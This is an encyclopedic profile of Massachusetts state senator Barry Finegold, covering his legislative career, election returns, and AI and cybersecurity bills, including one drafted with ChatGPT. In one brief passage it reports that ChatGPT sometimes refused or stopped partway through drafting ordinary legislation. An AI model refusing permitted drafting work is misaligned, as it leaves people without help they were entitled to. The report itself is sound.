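# Barry Finegold: the political career of a Massachusetts state senator and his turn to technology policy

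## Who is Barry Finegold, and what did he do in the Massachusetts House?

Barry Finegold is a Democratic state senator and real-estate lawyer from Andover, Massachusetts, a town north of Boston near the New Hampshire line. His Senate district, the Second Essex and Middlesex, covers all of Andover, Amesbury, Merrimac, Tewksbury and Wilmington and large parts of Haverhill and North Andover, according to Finegold's *About Barry*. In November 2026 he won another two-year term by 50,438 votes to 27,034, according to *Barry R Finegold*, a page in PD43+, the state's online election archive. He entered the state House in 1997, moved to the Senate in 2011, left after losing a 2014 primary for state treasurer, and returned in 2019.

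Finegold's main subject in the House, so far as he had one, was clean energy. Little he did there suggested that technology would become a large part of his work. His technology work since then ranges from a 2023 bill drafted with ChatGPT to the rules that the Senate passed in July 2026 for developers of the most capable AI models.

### How the General Court works

The Massachusetts legislature, called the General Court, has a House of Representatives with 160 members and a Senate with 40. It works in two-year sessions, and every seat in both chambers comes up for election at the end of each session.

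Most bills go first to a joint committee, which has members from both chambers and is co-chaired by a senator and a representative. The committee hears testimony and recommends whether the bill should advance. It may also rewrite the bill, or combine several bills, and report the result as a "new draft" under a new number. If the House and Senate pass different versions, three members from each chamber form a conference committee to negotiate a single text, which goes back to both chambers for a vote and then to the governor.

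A favourable committee report guarantees very little. On February 27, 2020, the Joint Committee on Revenue recommended a new draft of a fuel cell bill, which then went to the House committee that schedules business. The next entry in the history of Massachusetts General Court's *An Act relative to fuel cell technology* (2020), dated January 5, 2021, reads "No further action taken." The session had ended. The page lists the committee itself as the sponsor, which is common with new drafts and is one reason a legislator's claim to have written a law can be hard to check.

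### Education and the law firm

Much of the published information about Finegold's early life seems to come from Finegold himself. A biography on the site of WHDH, a Boston television station, dates from his second Senate term. *Barry Finegold*, a profile published several years later by NewDEAL Leaders, a network of Democratic state and local officials, repeats whole sentences from it. The two are best treated as a single source that is favorable to him.

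Finegold grew up in Andover and Tewksbury and attended public schools in both towns. He played football at Andover High School and at Franklin and Marshall College in Pennsylvania, where he studied government with a concentration in business. Vote Smart, a non-profit that compiles candidates' records, lists him at Franklin and Marshall from 1989 to 1993 and at the Massachusetts School of Law in Andover from 1994 to 1998. Ballotpedia's *Barry Finegold* also dates his law degree to 1998, and WHDH reports that he joined the Massachusetts bar that year. He therefore did much of his legal training while holding office, first in town office and then in the House, working by day and attending class at night. He later earned a master's degree in public administration at Harvard's Kennedy School, which he attended from 2001 to 2003 according to Vote Smart, while still serving as a legislator.

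Finegold founded the law firm Dalton & Finegold in Andover at the age of 29. Vote Smart dates the start of his partnership to 2000, which fits his birth in March 1971. BallotReady's voter guide, *Barry R. Finegold*, lists him as founding and managing partner. The firm mainly practices residential and commercial real estate law, and the WHDH biography adds estate planning and corporate law. NewDEAL Leaders places the firm among the hundred largest in the state, without citing a ranking. The firm later had a part in a software start-up.

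### From selectman to representative

Finegold's first office was a seat on Andover's Board of Selectmen, a type of elected board that runs many New England towns. He won it at 24, about a year before his House race. According to the WHDH and NewDEAL biographies, he beat long-serving incumbents and became the youngest selectman in the town's history.

Official returns show that Finegold narrowly won his House seat in 1996. In the Democratic primary for the 17th Essex district, he beat Denise Parsons, also of Andover, by 1,177 votes to 1,027, according to PD43+'s *1996 State Representative Democratic Primary 17th Essex District*. He carried Andover but lost Lawrence, the old mill city next door. In November he defeated the Republican James Fox, also of Andover, by 8,327 votes to 7,683. He led by just 17 votes in Andover and by 627 in Lawrence, according to PD43+'s *1996 State Representative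 General Election 17th Essex District*.

No later House race was that close. He took 66% in 1998 and had no opponent in 2000. In 2002 he beat Michael Frishman in the primary by 3,067 to 997. PD43+'s *2002 State Representative Democratic Primary 17th Essex District* includes part of Tewksbury, but the 1996 returns don't include the town, so the biographies that say he represented Andover, Tewksbury and Lawrence from the start are describing the district's later shape. In 2004 he beat Erik Eldracher, a Republican from Tewksbury, by 11,071 to 6,879, though Eldracher came within 42 votes of him in the Tewksbury precincts, according to PD43+'s *2004 State Representative General Election 17th Essex District*. He ran unopposed in 2006 and 2008.

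Finegold's seven wins gave him seven two-year terms, or fourteen years in the House, though some accounts give eleven. The official record, the Massachusetts General Court's *Representative Barry R. Finegold*, lists him in the House from 1997 to 2010. Sources that give 2011 as the end are counting the few days of January before the new legislature took its seats.

### Three measures and his part in them

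The earliest achievement in the usual account of Finegold's House career concerned traffic on Interstate 93, which runs from Boston past Andover into New Hampshire and is crowded with commuters from both states. He brought together legislators and officials from the two states to discuss the traffic, and the talks are said to have led to the opening of the breakdown lane to cars at rush hour. He won the Fenn Award for Political Leadership in 1999 for this work. (NewDEAL Leaders says he won it while a student at Harvard, but according to Vote Smart he started there two years later.) The award is fair evidence that people at the time thought he had done something useful. It is harder to tell how much he contributed to the decision, because a change in how the state runs a highway has no named sponsor, as a bill would.

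The Massachusetts General Court's Holocaust restitution law, *An Act Relative to Income Taxation and Certain Income Eligibility Calculations*, became law on May 2, 2000. Governments, banks and insurers were then returning money to survivors, who could owe state income tax on it or lose benefits that depended on having a low income. The act let victims of Nazi or other Axis persecution, and their heirs, deduct restitution payments, insurance proceeds and income from recovered assets when calculating their state tax. It also required state agencies to ignore the money when deciding who qualified for programmes with an income limit. The relief was retroactive to tax years beginning in 1998. Only the first person to recover an asset could claim the relief, which did not cover anything bought with the recovered money.

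Finegold is usually credited with writing this bill to help some 3,500 survivors in the state with claims on Swiss assets. The act as passed covers far more than Swiss assets and names no sponsor. His authorship is plausible, but the only evidence for it comes from biographical accounts.

His claim to the safe-haven law is weaker. The law lets a parent hand over a newborn at a hospital, police station or staffed fire station without fear of prosecution. In November 2002, when 41 states had such laws, the House gave one version preliminary approval while two others sat in its Ways and Means Committee, according to the Massachusetts Daily Collegian's *State passes Baby Safe Haven law in house* (2002). Massachusetts did not become the 47th state with one until July 30, 2004, when Lieutenant Governor Kerry Healey signed a bill that legislators had first proposed three years earlier, the Associated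 Press (2004) reported.

The statute is still in force. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Section 39 1/2*, the state accepts infants up to seven days old into foster care, and leaving a child does not by itself end the parent's rights. An August 2007 amendment, Massachusetts General Court's *An Act Relative to the Safe Placement of Newborn Infants*, required a report every two years on whether the programme was reducing unsafe abandonment and whether the children were finding adoptive homes. Finegold's name does not appear in either news report or either legal text. Biographical accounts list the act among his measures, but there were several versions over three years, so it is safer to call him a supporter than the author.

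### Hydrogen, Congress and the energy committee

Energy was the one subject Finegold kept returning to in the House. In the mid-2000s he promoted a package called the "Massachusetts Renewable Energy Road Map". It offered research grants and tax incentives to companies working on fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen without burning it, and a $1,500 state tax credit to people who bought hybrid cars. Government Fleet (2005) reported that the state Senate passed a bill to encourage hybrids in October 2005. But that bill relied mainly on a partial sales tax exemption, and Finegold sat in the other chamber, so the vote does not show that his tax credit became law.

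He is also usually credited with helping to create the Massachusetts Hydrogen Coalition, an industry group in Waltham. EEPower's *Massachusetts Hydrogen Coalition Unveil Fuel Cell Initiatives* put the future market at $46 billion and described seven proposals, including a state hydrogen centre and favourable tax treatment.

He campaigned on the same cause when he ran for Congress in 2007. Marty Meehan, who had represented the 5th district for almost 15 years, was leaving to become chancellor of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, and five Democrats competed in the special primary on September 4. The Phoenix's *Taking the Fifth* (2007) treated Niki Tsongas as the front-runner, largely because voters knew her as the widow of Senator Paul Tsongas. The others were Eileen Donoghue, a former mayor of Lowell, and three state representatives: Finegold, Jamie Eldridge and Jim Miceli.

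Finegold's campaign called for a federal tax credit for hydrogen fuelling equipment, stricter fuel-efficiency standards for cars and a $100 billion plan to make the federal government greener. The credit was meant to lower the high upfront cost of hydrogen infrastructure, according to a campaign statement preserved by Vote Smart, *Finegold Calls for Increased Fuel Efficiency Standards and Hydrogen Tax Credit*.

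In May his chances looked respectable. He had raised almost as much as the two leaders in the first quarter, and *My take on the Massachusetts Fifth* (2007), on the liberal politics blog Blue Mass Group, argued that someone might win such a crowded race with 21% of the vote, which a solid home base could supply. Michael Capuano, then mayor of Somerville, had won his seat in Congress in much the same way in 1998. By the end of August the field had narrowed. A poll in Roll Call's *Tsongas Is Favored Today* (2007) put Tsongas at 40%, Donoghue at 29% and Eldridge at 15%, and observers were calling it a two-way contest.

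Tsongas won with 19,821 votes, or 35.6%, to Donoghue's 17,385. Finegold came fourth, behind Eldridge, with 6,999 votes, or 12.6%. The home-base theory held in Andover and almost nowhere else. He came first there with 2,015 votes, nearly half the town's total, according to PD43+'s *2007 U.S. House Special Democratic Primary 5th Congressional District*. In Lawrence, part of which he had represented for a decade, he came third. In Tewksbury, Miceli beat him by more than five to one. In Lowell, which cast the most ballots in the district, he received only 514 of 9,328.

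He still had his House seat, and ten weeks later he was back on hydrogen. On November 13, 2007, he filed an amendment to a large energy bill, and its text, in Massachusetts House of Representatives' *79 Amendments offered to H 4365* (2007), is the most detailed record of what he wanted from the state in those years. It had four main parts:

- Matching grants for hydrogen and fuel-cell research and demonstration projects, covering up to half of a project's cost and no more than $500,000 each, from a budget of $10 million over five years.
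- A tax credit of 30% for buying and installing fuel-cell equipment, with a ceiling of $1,000 per kilowatt for generators.
- A payment to fuel-cell companies that created at least ten manufacturing jobs in a year, equal to half the state income tax withheld from the salaries. At the 5.3% rate then in force, $1 million in salaries would have earned a company $26,500, spread over three years.
- A research institute that several Massachusetts universities would run jointly.

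Finegold sponsored the amendment in his own name but may not have written it. Less than two hours earlier, Representative Spellane of Worcester had filed two amendments for the same institute in nearly identical language. The main difference was that Spellane chose Worcester Polytechnic Institute to run it, while Finegold left the choice of university to the state's environment secretary. Finegold's version also opens by describing the benefits of hydrogen legislation in the past tense, as if it had already passed, and urges the Massachusetts Hydrogen Coalition to join a state policy group on small-scale power generation. This suggests that both men were working from an industry proposal, probably the coalition's own, which is ordinary practice in a state legislature. The document shows that Finegold offered the amendment, but not whether the House adopted it.

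In 2009 he became House chair of the Joint Committee on Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy, his most senior post in the House. He and a Senate counterpart led the committee, which handled bills on electricity, gas and telephone service. According to the WHDH biography, he championed renewable-energy policies there that helped make Massachusetts "a leader in clean energy", but the biography does not link this claim to any particular bill. He held the post for one session. In 2010 he ran for the state Senate instead of seeking an eighth House term.

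## How did he win, give up and regain a Senate seat?

Finegold won his Senate seat in 2010 largely because of votes from one city, Lawrence. He gave the seat up in 2014 to run for state treasurer and regained it in 2018 with less than half of the primary vote. Four years later, redistricting removed Lawrence from his district.

### The open seat in 2010

The Second Essex and Middlesex district then consisted of Andover, Dracut, Lawrence and Tewksbury. Its senator, the Democrat Susan Tucker, was retiring, according to Wikipedia's article on Finegold, and four Democrats entered the September primary. Finegold received 4,259 votes, about 1,000 more than the runner-up. This was only 38% of the vote, but he won because Massachusetts has no run-offs. He lost Andover, his home town, to one rival by 1,514 votes to 1,111, and Dracut to another by 684 to 560, according to the Massachusetts Secretary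 of State's *2010 State Senate Democratic Primary*. The Andover result was weak for someone who had represented the town for fourteen years, and he owed the nomination to voters in Lawrence and Tewksbury.

In November he faced two more candidates from Andover: Jamison Tomasek, a Republican, and Jodi Oberto, an independent with Tea Party backing. Finegold won with 25,385 votes to Tomasek's 19,939 and Oberto's 2,535. The Massachusetts Secretary of State's *2010 State Senate General Election* shows that he carried Andover by only 96 votes and lost Tewksbury by 50 and Dracut by 642. He won Lawrence by 6,042 votes, more than his margin in the whole district.

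Two years later he beat the Republican Paul Adams by 44,394 votes to 23,716 and carried all four communities, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State's *2012 State Senate General Election*. Well over half of his lead still came from Lawrence, but this time he would have won without the city.

### The 2014 election law

Finegold's main work in these years was on voting. As Senate chair of the Joint Committee on Election Laws, he led the Senate's work on a bill that Governor Deval Patrick signed in May 2014. The law had four main parts:

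- Early voting. Until then, anyone who wanted to vote before Election Day needed an absentee ballot and a reason the law accepted, such as being out of town. The act opened early voting to every registered voter for roughly two weeks before each November state election, starting in 2016.
- Online registration. Residents whose signature was already on file with the state's motor vehicle registry could register to vote on a website instead of on paper.
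- Preregistration. Teenagers could sign up at 16 or 17, and the registration would take effect when they turned 18.
- Post-election audits. After each presidential election, officials would count the ballots by hand in a random 3% of precincts and compare the results with the machine totals.

The Senate had passed a broader version that also included same-day registration, which lets people who are missing from the voter rolls, perhaps because they have just moved, register at the polls and vote immediately. The House had not included it, and the conference committee left it out. Massachusetts therefore kept its rule that voters had to register at least 20 days before an election. The signed law made voting considerably easier for people already on the rolls but did nothing for those who missed the deadline, whom same-day registration would have helped most.

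Twelve years later, in November 2026, same-day registration went before voters as Question 4, one of nine measures listed in *2026 Massachusetts General Election Results* (Hense, 2026).

### The race for treasurer

By the time Patrick signed the election law, Finegold was already running for state treasurer. He had announced in January 2014 that he would seek the Democratic nomination for the post, which the incumbent, Steven Grossman, was leaving to run for governor. Finegold's Senate seat was up for election that autumn, and he gave it up to run for treasurer.

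The Massachusetts treasurer manages and invests the state's cash, handles its borrowing and oversees the retirement system for public employees. The office returns abandoned property and runs financial education programmes, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts down ballot state executive elections, 2014*. It also runs the state lottery, which then took in about $5 billion a year and passed about $1 billion of it to cities and towns.

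Finegold had two opponents. Deb Goldberg had chaired the Board of Selectmen in Brookline, next to Boston, and came from the family that founded the Stop & Shop supermarket chain. Tom Conroy was a state representative from Wayland with a background in finance. All three gave half-hour interviews to a political podcast, whose host summarised them on Blue Mass Group.

The state had not set aside enough money for the pensions it had promised its workers. Finegold's most specific proposal was to close that gap by 2036, starting with several years of payments 10% higher than planned. He also wanted to invest pension money in ways that would create jobs in Massachusetts, send more money to cities and towns, and teach people more about personal finance. The host thought the pension plan was specific but found the rest derivative of what Grossman was already doing, and endorsed Goldberg. The criticism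 seems fair, but Goldberg and Conroy were also promising to build on Grossman's work. All three candidates worried that the state's new casinos would draw gamblers away from the lottery, and none had a detailed answer.

He presented himself as a self-made man who had started out in a housing project in Boston's Hyde Park neighbourhood. He also pointed to his votes against the death penalty and for same-sex marriage, cast even though many of his constituents disagreed.

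At the state Democratic convention in June, Finegold received about 27% of the delegates' votes, the smallest share of the three candidates. All three passed the 15% needed to get on the primary ballot.

That summer, Finegold took up the cause of workers at Market Basket, a supermarket chain based in Tewksbury, in his Senate district. The company had fired its president, Arthur T. Demoulas. Employees protested to get him back, and many customers stayed away in support. Most Massachusetts politicians sided with the workers, but Finegold was unusually prominent, and WHAV, a Haverhill radio station, credited the dispute with raising his profile.

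Some Blue Mass Group readers were sceptical. One called his involvement opportunistic, and another, a Goldberg supporter, cited state campaign finance records showing that Demoulas had given Finegold the maximum donation in both 2013 and 2014. Both commenters were partisans in a contested primary, and it is not unusual for a large local employer to give money to the local senator. A union member made a more substantive case for Goldberg, arguing that she, unlike her opponents, opposed raising the state's cap on charter schools, and that she had not voted for legislation that took away municipal workers' right to bargain over health care costs. The union member did not say how Finegold had voted on that legislation.

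Goldberg won the primary on September 9 with 202,819 votes, or 42.7%. Finegold came second with 149,470, or 31.4%, and Conroy third with 122,198, or 25.7%. The totals line in the Massachusetts Secretary of State's *2014 Treasurer Democratic Primary* gives Finegold 143,364 because it omits his 6,106 votes in Barnstable County. Ballotpedia also reports the higher figure.

He carried only one of the fourteen counties, Essex, which includes Andover and Lawrence, by 29,719 votes to Goldberg's 20,811. About two-thirds of her statewide lead came from Norfolk, Suffolk and Middlesex counties, in and around Boston. He finished third in the western counties of Berkshire, Hampden and Hampshire, and on Nantucket.

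Closer to home, Finegold did far better than he had in the 2007 race for Congress. He took 1,623 votes in Tewksbury to Goldberg's 425, and 1,342 in Dracut to her 481, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State. He also won Lowell, where he had received very few votes seven years earlier, by 2,823 to 1,512. Market Basket may have helped, but the chain's home territory was also his own, so the returns can't be used to separate its effect from his local support.

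Finegold also raised much less money than Goldberg. Ballotpedia lists $316,129 for him and $2,854,163 for her, about nine times as much. Her total includes money for the November election, so the gap during the primary was probably smaller. But he was running statewide with less than the $431,913 that Ballotpedia reports for his 2012 Senate race. About one voter in seven left the treasurer's line blank, a sign that the contest received little attention.

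### The return in 2018

Barbara L'Italien, a former state representative, won the Democratic nomination for the seat Finegold had left, beating two candidates from Lawrence, including Pavel Payano, who later ran against Finegold. In November she defeated the Republican Alex Vispoli, an Andover selectman, by 24,559 votes to 21,529. She lost Andover, Dracut and Tewksbury but won because of Lawrence, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State's *2014 State Senate General Election*. The pattern was the same as in 2010, but more pronounced.

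Finegold was out of the Senate for four years and worked at Qualia, a software company, in 2015 and 2016. In 2018, when Niki Tsongas retired, L'Italien ran for Congress and left her own Senate seat open.

Finegold was well known in the district and had held the seat before, but he won the 2018 Democratic primary with only 47.3% of the vote. He received 9,434 votes to Mike Armano's 6,426 and Payano's 4,098, according to Ballotpedia's *Mike Armano*. Armano won Dracut by 579 votes. Payano won Lawrence with 3,181 votes to Finegold's 2,753, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State's *2018 State Senate Democratic Primary*.

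Finegold won because of his support in Andover, where he received 3,297 votes, more than twice as many as Armano and Payano combined. Andover had preferred another Democrat in 2010. Lawrence's Democrats had helped him win his first Senate nomination, but many of them now wanted a senator from their own city.

He won the general election more comfortably, beating the Republican Joseph Espinola III by 35,854 votes to 21,202 and losing only the town of Dracut. He returned to the Senate in January 2019, where his committee posts would lead him towards technology. He ran unopposed in 2020.

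### A district without Lawrence

States redraw their legislative districts after each ten-year census to keep their populations roughly equal. In Massachusetts the legislature draws the lines and the governor can veto them. State law calls for contiguous districts that keep towns and cities whole where possible, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts State Senate 2nd Essex and Middlesex District*.

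The map used for the 2022 election took Lawrence and Dracut out of Finegold's district. He kept Andover and Tewksbury and gained Amesbury, Merrimac, Wilmington and parts of Haverhill and North Andover. Lawrence, Methuen and the rest of Haverhill formed a new district where most residents belonged to racial and ethnic minorities. Payano won that seat in 2022 and joined Finegold in the Senate.

The change removed the city whose vothad twice kept Democrats from losing the old district, and the town where Finegold had struggled most. It also meant he had to introduce himself to voters in five new communities at once. His Republican opponent, Salvatore DeFranco, came from Haverhill, the largest of the five.

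Finegold refused to debate DeFranco. He had the support of Haverhill's elected Democrats and, according to Ballotpedia, raised $925,202 for the cycle, more than twice what he had raised in 2012. WHAV reported that DeFranco seemed to have more lawn signs, but he lost his home city of Haverhill by an official count of 8,593 to 7,846.

Finegold won the district by 42,932 votes to 31,926, or 57.3%, and carried all seven communities, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State's *2022 State Senate General Election*. Several were close, including Merrimac, which he won by 198 votes, and Wilmington, which he won by 389. He won Tewksbury by 553 votes after what Tewksbury Carnation's *Finegold Takes Tewksbury, Wins New 2nd Essex & Middlesex District* (2022) described as fierce competition.

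The table gives his vote lead over the Republican candidate in each contested general election with official results by community. A minus sign means he lost that community.

| Community | 2010 | 2012 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andover | 96 | 2,449 | 4,941 | 5,117 |
| Tewksbury | −50 | 2,713 | 1,363 | 553 |
| Dracut | −642 | 2,796 | −1,045 | Not in district |
| Lawrence | 6,042 | 12,720 | 9,393 | Not in district |
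| Amesbury | Not in district | Not in district | Not in district | 2,103 |
| North Andover (part) | Not in district | Not in district | Not in district | 1,899 |
| Haverhill (part) | Not in district | Not in district | Not in district | 747 |
| Wilmington | Not in district | Not in district | Not in district | 389 |
| Merrimac | Not in district | Not in district | Not in district | 198 |
| Whole district | 5,446 | 20,678 | 14,652 | 11,006 |

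Finegold barely carried Andover in 2010, but the town supplied almost half of his lead in 2022. This was partly because prosperous suburbs around Boston moved towards the Democrats in those years, which would probably have made Andover safer for any Democratic incumbent. Tewksbury moved away from the Democrats after 2012, even though Finegold had partly grown up there.

### 2024 and 2026

Finegold had no opponent in 2024 and received 73,764 votes. In September 2026 he was again the only candidate on the Democratic primary ballot and received 21,178 votes, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State's *2026 State Senate Democratic Primary*. The Republican nominee, Ted Semesnyei, was also unopposed in his primary and received 6,909 votes, according to the Secretary of State's *Theodore T. Semesnyei*.

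Finegold won the general election on November 3 with 65.1% of the vote to Semesnyei's 34.9%, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of State. His margin of 23,404 votes was more than double his margin over DeFranco in the same district four years earlier, and Semesnyei received almost 5,000 fewer votes than DeFranco had.

National politics probably explains part of the difference. Midterm elections tend to go against the president's party, and Finegold took 53% in 2010 and 57% in 2022, when Democrats held the White House, but 63% in 2018 and 65% in 2026, when a Republican did. Four elections, against four different opponents and under two different maps, are too few to confirm this.

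## How did technology policy become a focus of his work?

Technology became a regular part of Finegold's work in 2021, when he became chair of a legislative committee on information technology and cybersecurity. He had worked closely with a software start-up while he was out of office, but he does not seem to have given that as a reason for his later bills. His staff used ChatGPT to draft the best known of them, a January 2023 bill on generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request). Neither that bill nor a 2024 bill on faked campaign videos passed.

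### Qualia

Qualia makes software for title companies and real-estate lawyers, who confirm that a seller owns a property, hold the buyer's money and prepare the documents for a sale. Nate Baker, its chief executive, told SaaS Club, a podcast for software founders, that the company found its first customer in about July 2015. One of Baker's co-founders had gone to an industry conference in a Stanford sweatshirt, on an investor's advice. Finegold walked up to him and agreed to become a customer almost on the spot. (Baker remembers him as a sitting state senator, but he had left the Senate that January.)

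The customer was his law firm, Dalton & Finegold. According to Qualia's tenth-anniversary account, the founders moved into Finegold's basement and watched the firm's staff at work. He told them that his existing software could not track files properly and that he wanted something as easy to use as an airline's booking site. Baker recalls that employees took turns living in the basement for about two years, and that he and Finegold sold the product door to door to other title firms, including one of Finegold's main competitors. Both accounts come from the company, so their agreement is weak evidence, but they are consistent with his being on its payroll in 2015 and 2016.

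It is not clear that this experience led to his work on technology policy. Qualia's account does not mention legislation, and when reporters asked Finegold in 2023 why he wanted to regulate AI, he talked about Facebook. The experience probably made him more comfortable with software than most legislators are, but that is a guess.

Finegold's business interests overlapped with his lawmaking in March 2023, when the Senate was about to act on a bill that would, among other things, let notaries handle some legal documents remotely. In his *Disclosure by a Public Official* (2023), he reported that he had a financial interest in a law firm that could use remote notarization to serve its clients, and that he owned commercial and rental property. State law allows a legislator to take part after making such a disclosure.

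### From election law to technology

The Massachusetts Legislature's records show how his committee work changed after he returned to the Senate.

| Session | Joint committees he chaired | Other relevant posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Election Laws; Public Service | Vice chair, State Administration and Regulatory Oversight |
| 2021–22 | Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity; Election Laws | Vice chair, Public Service; member, Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy |
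| 2023–24 | Economic Development and Emerging Technologies | Member, Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity; member, Telecommunications, Utilities and Energy |

His first two committee chairmanships, Election Laws and Public Service, had little to do with technology. He had already led Election Laws during his first spell in the Senate, and Public Service deals with the pay, pensions and hiring of government employees.

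The technology committee considers bills on cyber threats, broadband, mobile networks and the internet, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity*. As its Senate chair, Finegold had a large say in which bills advanced, including his own. On October 27, 2021, the committee held a two-hour hearing whose agenda included his bills to create a state office of data protection, prevent cybercrime in schools and secure "internet fairness" for local newspapers and musicians. He also filed bills that session to make internet service more reliable and help people get broadband.

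Finegold could also stop bills. In February 2022 he signed an order sending a group of them for further study, which in Massachusetts usually ends a bill's chances for the session. The group included Senator Michael Moore's proposal to protect personal information. A year later Moore became Senate chair of the committee (Senator Mike Moore, *Senator Moore Announces Legislative Committee Assignments*, 2023), and Finegold's AI bill went to Moore's committee for a recommendation.

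Finegold had moved to the Economic Development and Emerging Technologies committee, a broader and probably more powerful post. The committee covers business in general, along with science, biotechnology, medical devices and workforce training, according to South Boston Today's *Rep. Biele Receives Legislative Committee Assignments*. The post gave him a say in how the state spends money on new industries, whereas the technology committee had mostly dealt with rules. He still held the chair in 2025, according to *Legislative Committee Chairs* (2025).

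### Privacy, cybersecurity and cryptocurrency

In the 2023–24 session Finegold sponsored about sixty measures, and roughly a dozen concerned technology, going by the Massachusetts Legislature's list. Four of them show what interested him apart from AI:

- S.227, the Massachusetts Information Privacy and Security Act, was a general privacy bill. It went to the committee he chaired, but it did not become law.
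- S.30 dealt with security breaches that expose sensitive information. The technology committee merged it into a larger bill, which died at the end of the session.
- S.32 dealt with the state's response to cyberattacks. The committee merged it into the same bill.
- S.29 would have set up a commission, including legislators, to study cryptocurrency and blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which cryptocurrencies run. It received a favourable report on March 28, 2024, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, but got no further, and he filed the proposal again in 2025.

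Most of the bills he sponsored had nothing to do with technology. The SAVE Students Act, filed with Representative Vanna Howard, concerned safety and violence education in schools. Another bill, on preventing suicide, appears to be that session's version of Conrad's Law, which would make it a crime to pressure someone into suicide. The proposal is named after Conrad Roy, a Massachusetts teenager who killed himself in 2014 after his girlfriend urged him to in text messages. He also sponsored bills on nurse licensing, the sale and lease of town land, and making the blue-spotted salamander the official state amphibian.

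### The bill drafted with ChatGPT

Finegold filed S.31 on January 20, 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wanted to demonstrate what the program could do as well as regulate it, and he put ChatGPT's name in the bill's title.

ChatGPT sometimes refused to write a bill or stopped halfway through, according to Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills*. It also repeated the staff's instructions back to them and could not fully format a Massachusetts statute. Finegold told WBZ NewsRadio, a Boston station, that his office had to supply several of the main ideas, including the attorney general's role, the risk assessments and the rules on plagiarism. ChatGPT defined a key term, expanded the list of standards for AI companies and clarified how registration would work.

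Finegold estimated that ChatGPT got the bill "70 percent" of the way there, and compared it to a self-driving car, which works well until it snows. The figure is only an impression, and since the staff supplied much of the substance, it probably describes the wording better than the policy. Axios' *Massachusetts could rein in ChatGPT* (2023) reported that, according to his office, the program had also added, without prompting, a statement that blamed any errors on the human authors. The statement became the last section of the bill.

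The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023) applied to any company operating a generative model with at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. This threshold was low even then, since OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Press accounts nevertheless described the bill as aimed at the largest AI companies.

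The main requirements were:

- Registration. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, a company would have to register with the attorney general and describe its model's capacity, training data, intended use and design. It would also have to explain how it collected, stored and protected data. The attorney general would keep a public list of registered companies.
- Risk assessments. Companies would regularly look for foreseeable harms from their products and try to reduce them. The bill did not say how often, or require them to show the results to anyone.
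- Watermarks. A model would have to put a distinctive mark in all the text it produced, or else the company would have to give users a way to check whether a particular text came from the model.
- Informed consent. Companies would need people's consent before collecting, using or disclosing their data. They would have to delete the data, or remove identifying details, once the model no longer needed it.

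Companies would also have had to protect training data and prevent the use of their models for illegal discrimination. The attorney general would have been able to write detailed regulations and sue violators under the state's consumer protection law.

Finegold's main argument for regulating AI early was that government had waited too long with social media. Fifteen years earlier, he said, people had not realized how influential Facebook would become, and legislators had failed to set limits as it grew. He did not regard AI companies as "the enemy" and thought clear rules would help them too, according to Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*, a reprint of an interview with the news site MassLive.

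He considered the watermark the most important part of the bill. New York City's education department had just blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks, and he thought it would not have done so if people could identify machine-written text. That seems too optimistic, because although a watermark might have eased the worry about cheating, the department had also cited concerns about the safety and accuracy of what ChatGPT wrote. In the WBZ interview, Finegold also raised the possibility of job losses, but the bill did not address employment.

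Andrew Sellars, a law professor at Boston University, found the bill fun and provocative but "a bit vapid", as he found ChatGPT's writing in general. He told Li, in *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT*, that the provisions on discrimination and plagiarism needed clearer definitions. On watermarking, he said, "I don't see a technical solution for what they're proposing there."

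Finegold's office replied that the rules would not hold back the industry and would give new companies "some rules to play by". This addresses a complaint about cost but not one about feasibility. The bill contains a better reply, since it let a company offer an authentication process instead of a watermark. The company could, for example, keep a record of its model's output and let a teacher search it. But a student could defeat that check by rewording the text, which can also remove the statistical patterns that text watermarks usually rely on.

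The consent rule looks harder to defend. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text from the web, and they have no practical way to contact everyone who wrote it. Read literally, the rule could have made it impossible to offer ChatGPT in Massachusetts, which Finegold plainly did not want. The attorney general might have softened the rule by regulation, but the bill contained no guidance on how to do so.

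### What became of S.31

Moore's committee scheduled a hearing on the bill for July 13, 2023, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023). Senator Adam Gomez, the only co-sponsor, had signed on three days earlier.

On December 28 the committee combined S.31 with twelve other bills, including Finegold's S.30 and S.32, in a new 45-page draft, S.2539, which was mostly about cybersecurity. When the committee announced the draft, its House chair, Tricia Farley-Bouvier, spoke of helping governments and small businesses recover from cyberattacks, according to Senator Mike Moore's *Landmark Cybersecurity and AI Bill Approved by Legislative Committee* (2023).

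The draft covered Finegold's other two subjects in detail. It widened the state's data-breach law to cover fingerprints, genetic and medical information, precise location and online login details. One change favoured companies, which would have to notify people of a breach only if it posed a foreseeable risk of harm. Public agencies would report cyberattacks to a state security centre, which would have 24 hours to alert a new response team. Owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, would also have to report attacks.

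The AI section of the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023) kept much less of S.31, without its requirements for a watermark and a register of companies. It created a 21-member board to examine and write rules for "automated decision systems", software that helps governments or businesses make decisions about people. The board could also regulate training data, and the draft repeated Finegold's requirements on security, consent and deletion in nearly the same words. It sensibly avoided the problem in the original by leaving the board to define consent. Violators faced fines of up to $1,000 a day.

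So the draft applied mainly to organisations that use AI to make decisions, while Finegold had been trying to regulate the companies that build it. The change made little practical difference, because the bill went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee, which reviews bills that cost money, and stayed there until the session ended. Moore filed it again in January 2025.

### Deepfakes in election campaigns

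Finegold's next AI bill was narrower and drew on his years of work on election law. He filed S.2730 on January 4, 2024, to deal with deepfakes, realistic but false recordings or images of real people. Less than three weeks later, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The bill got more attention as a result.

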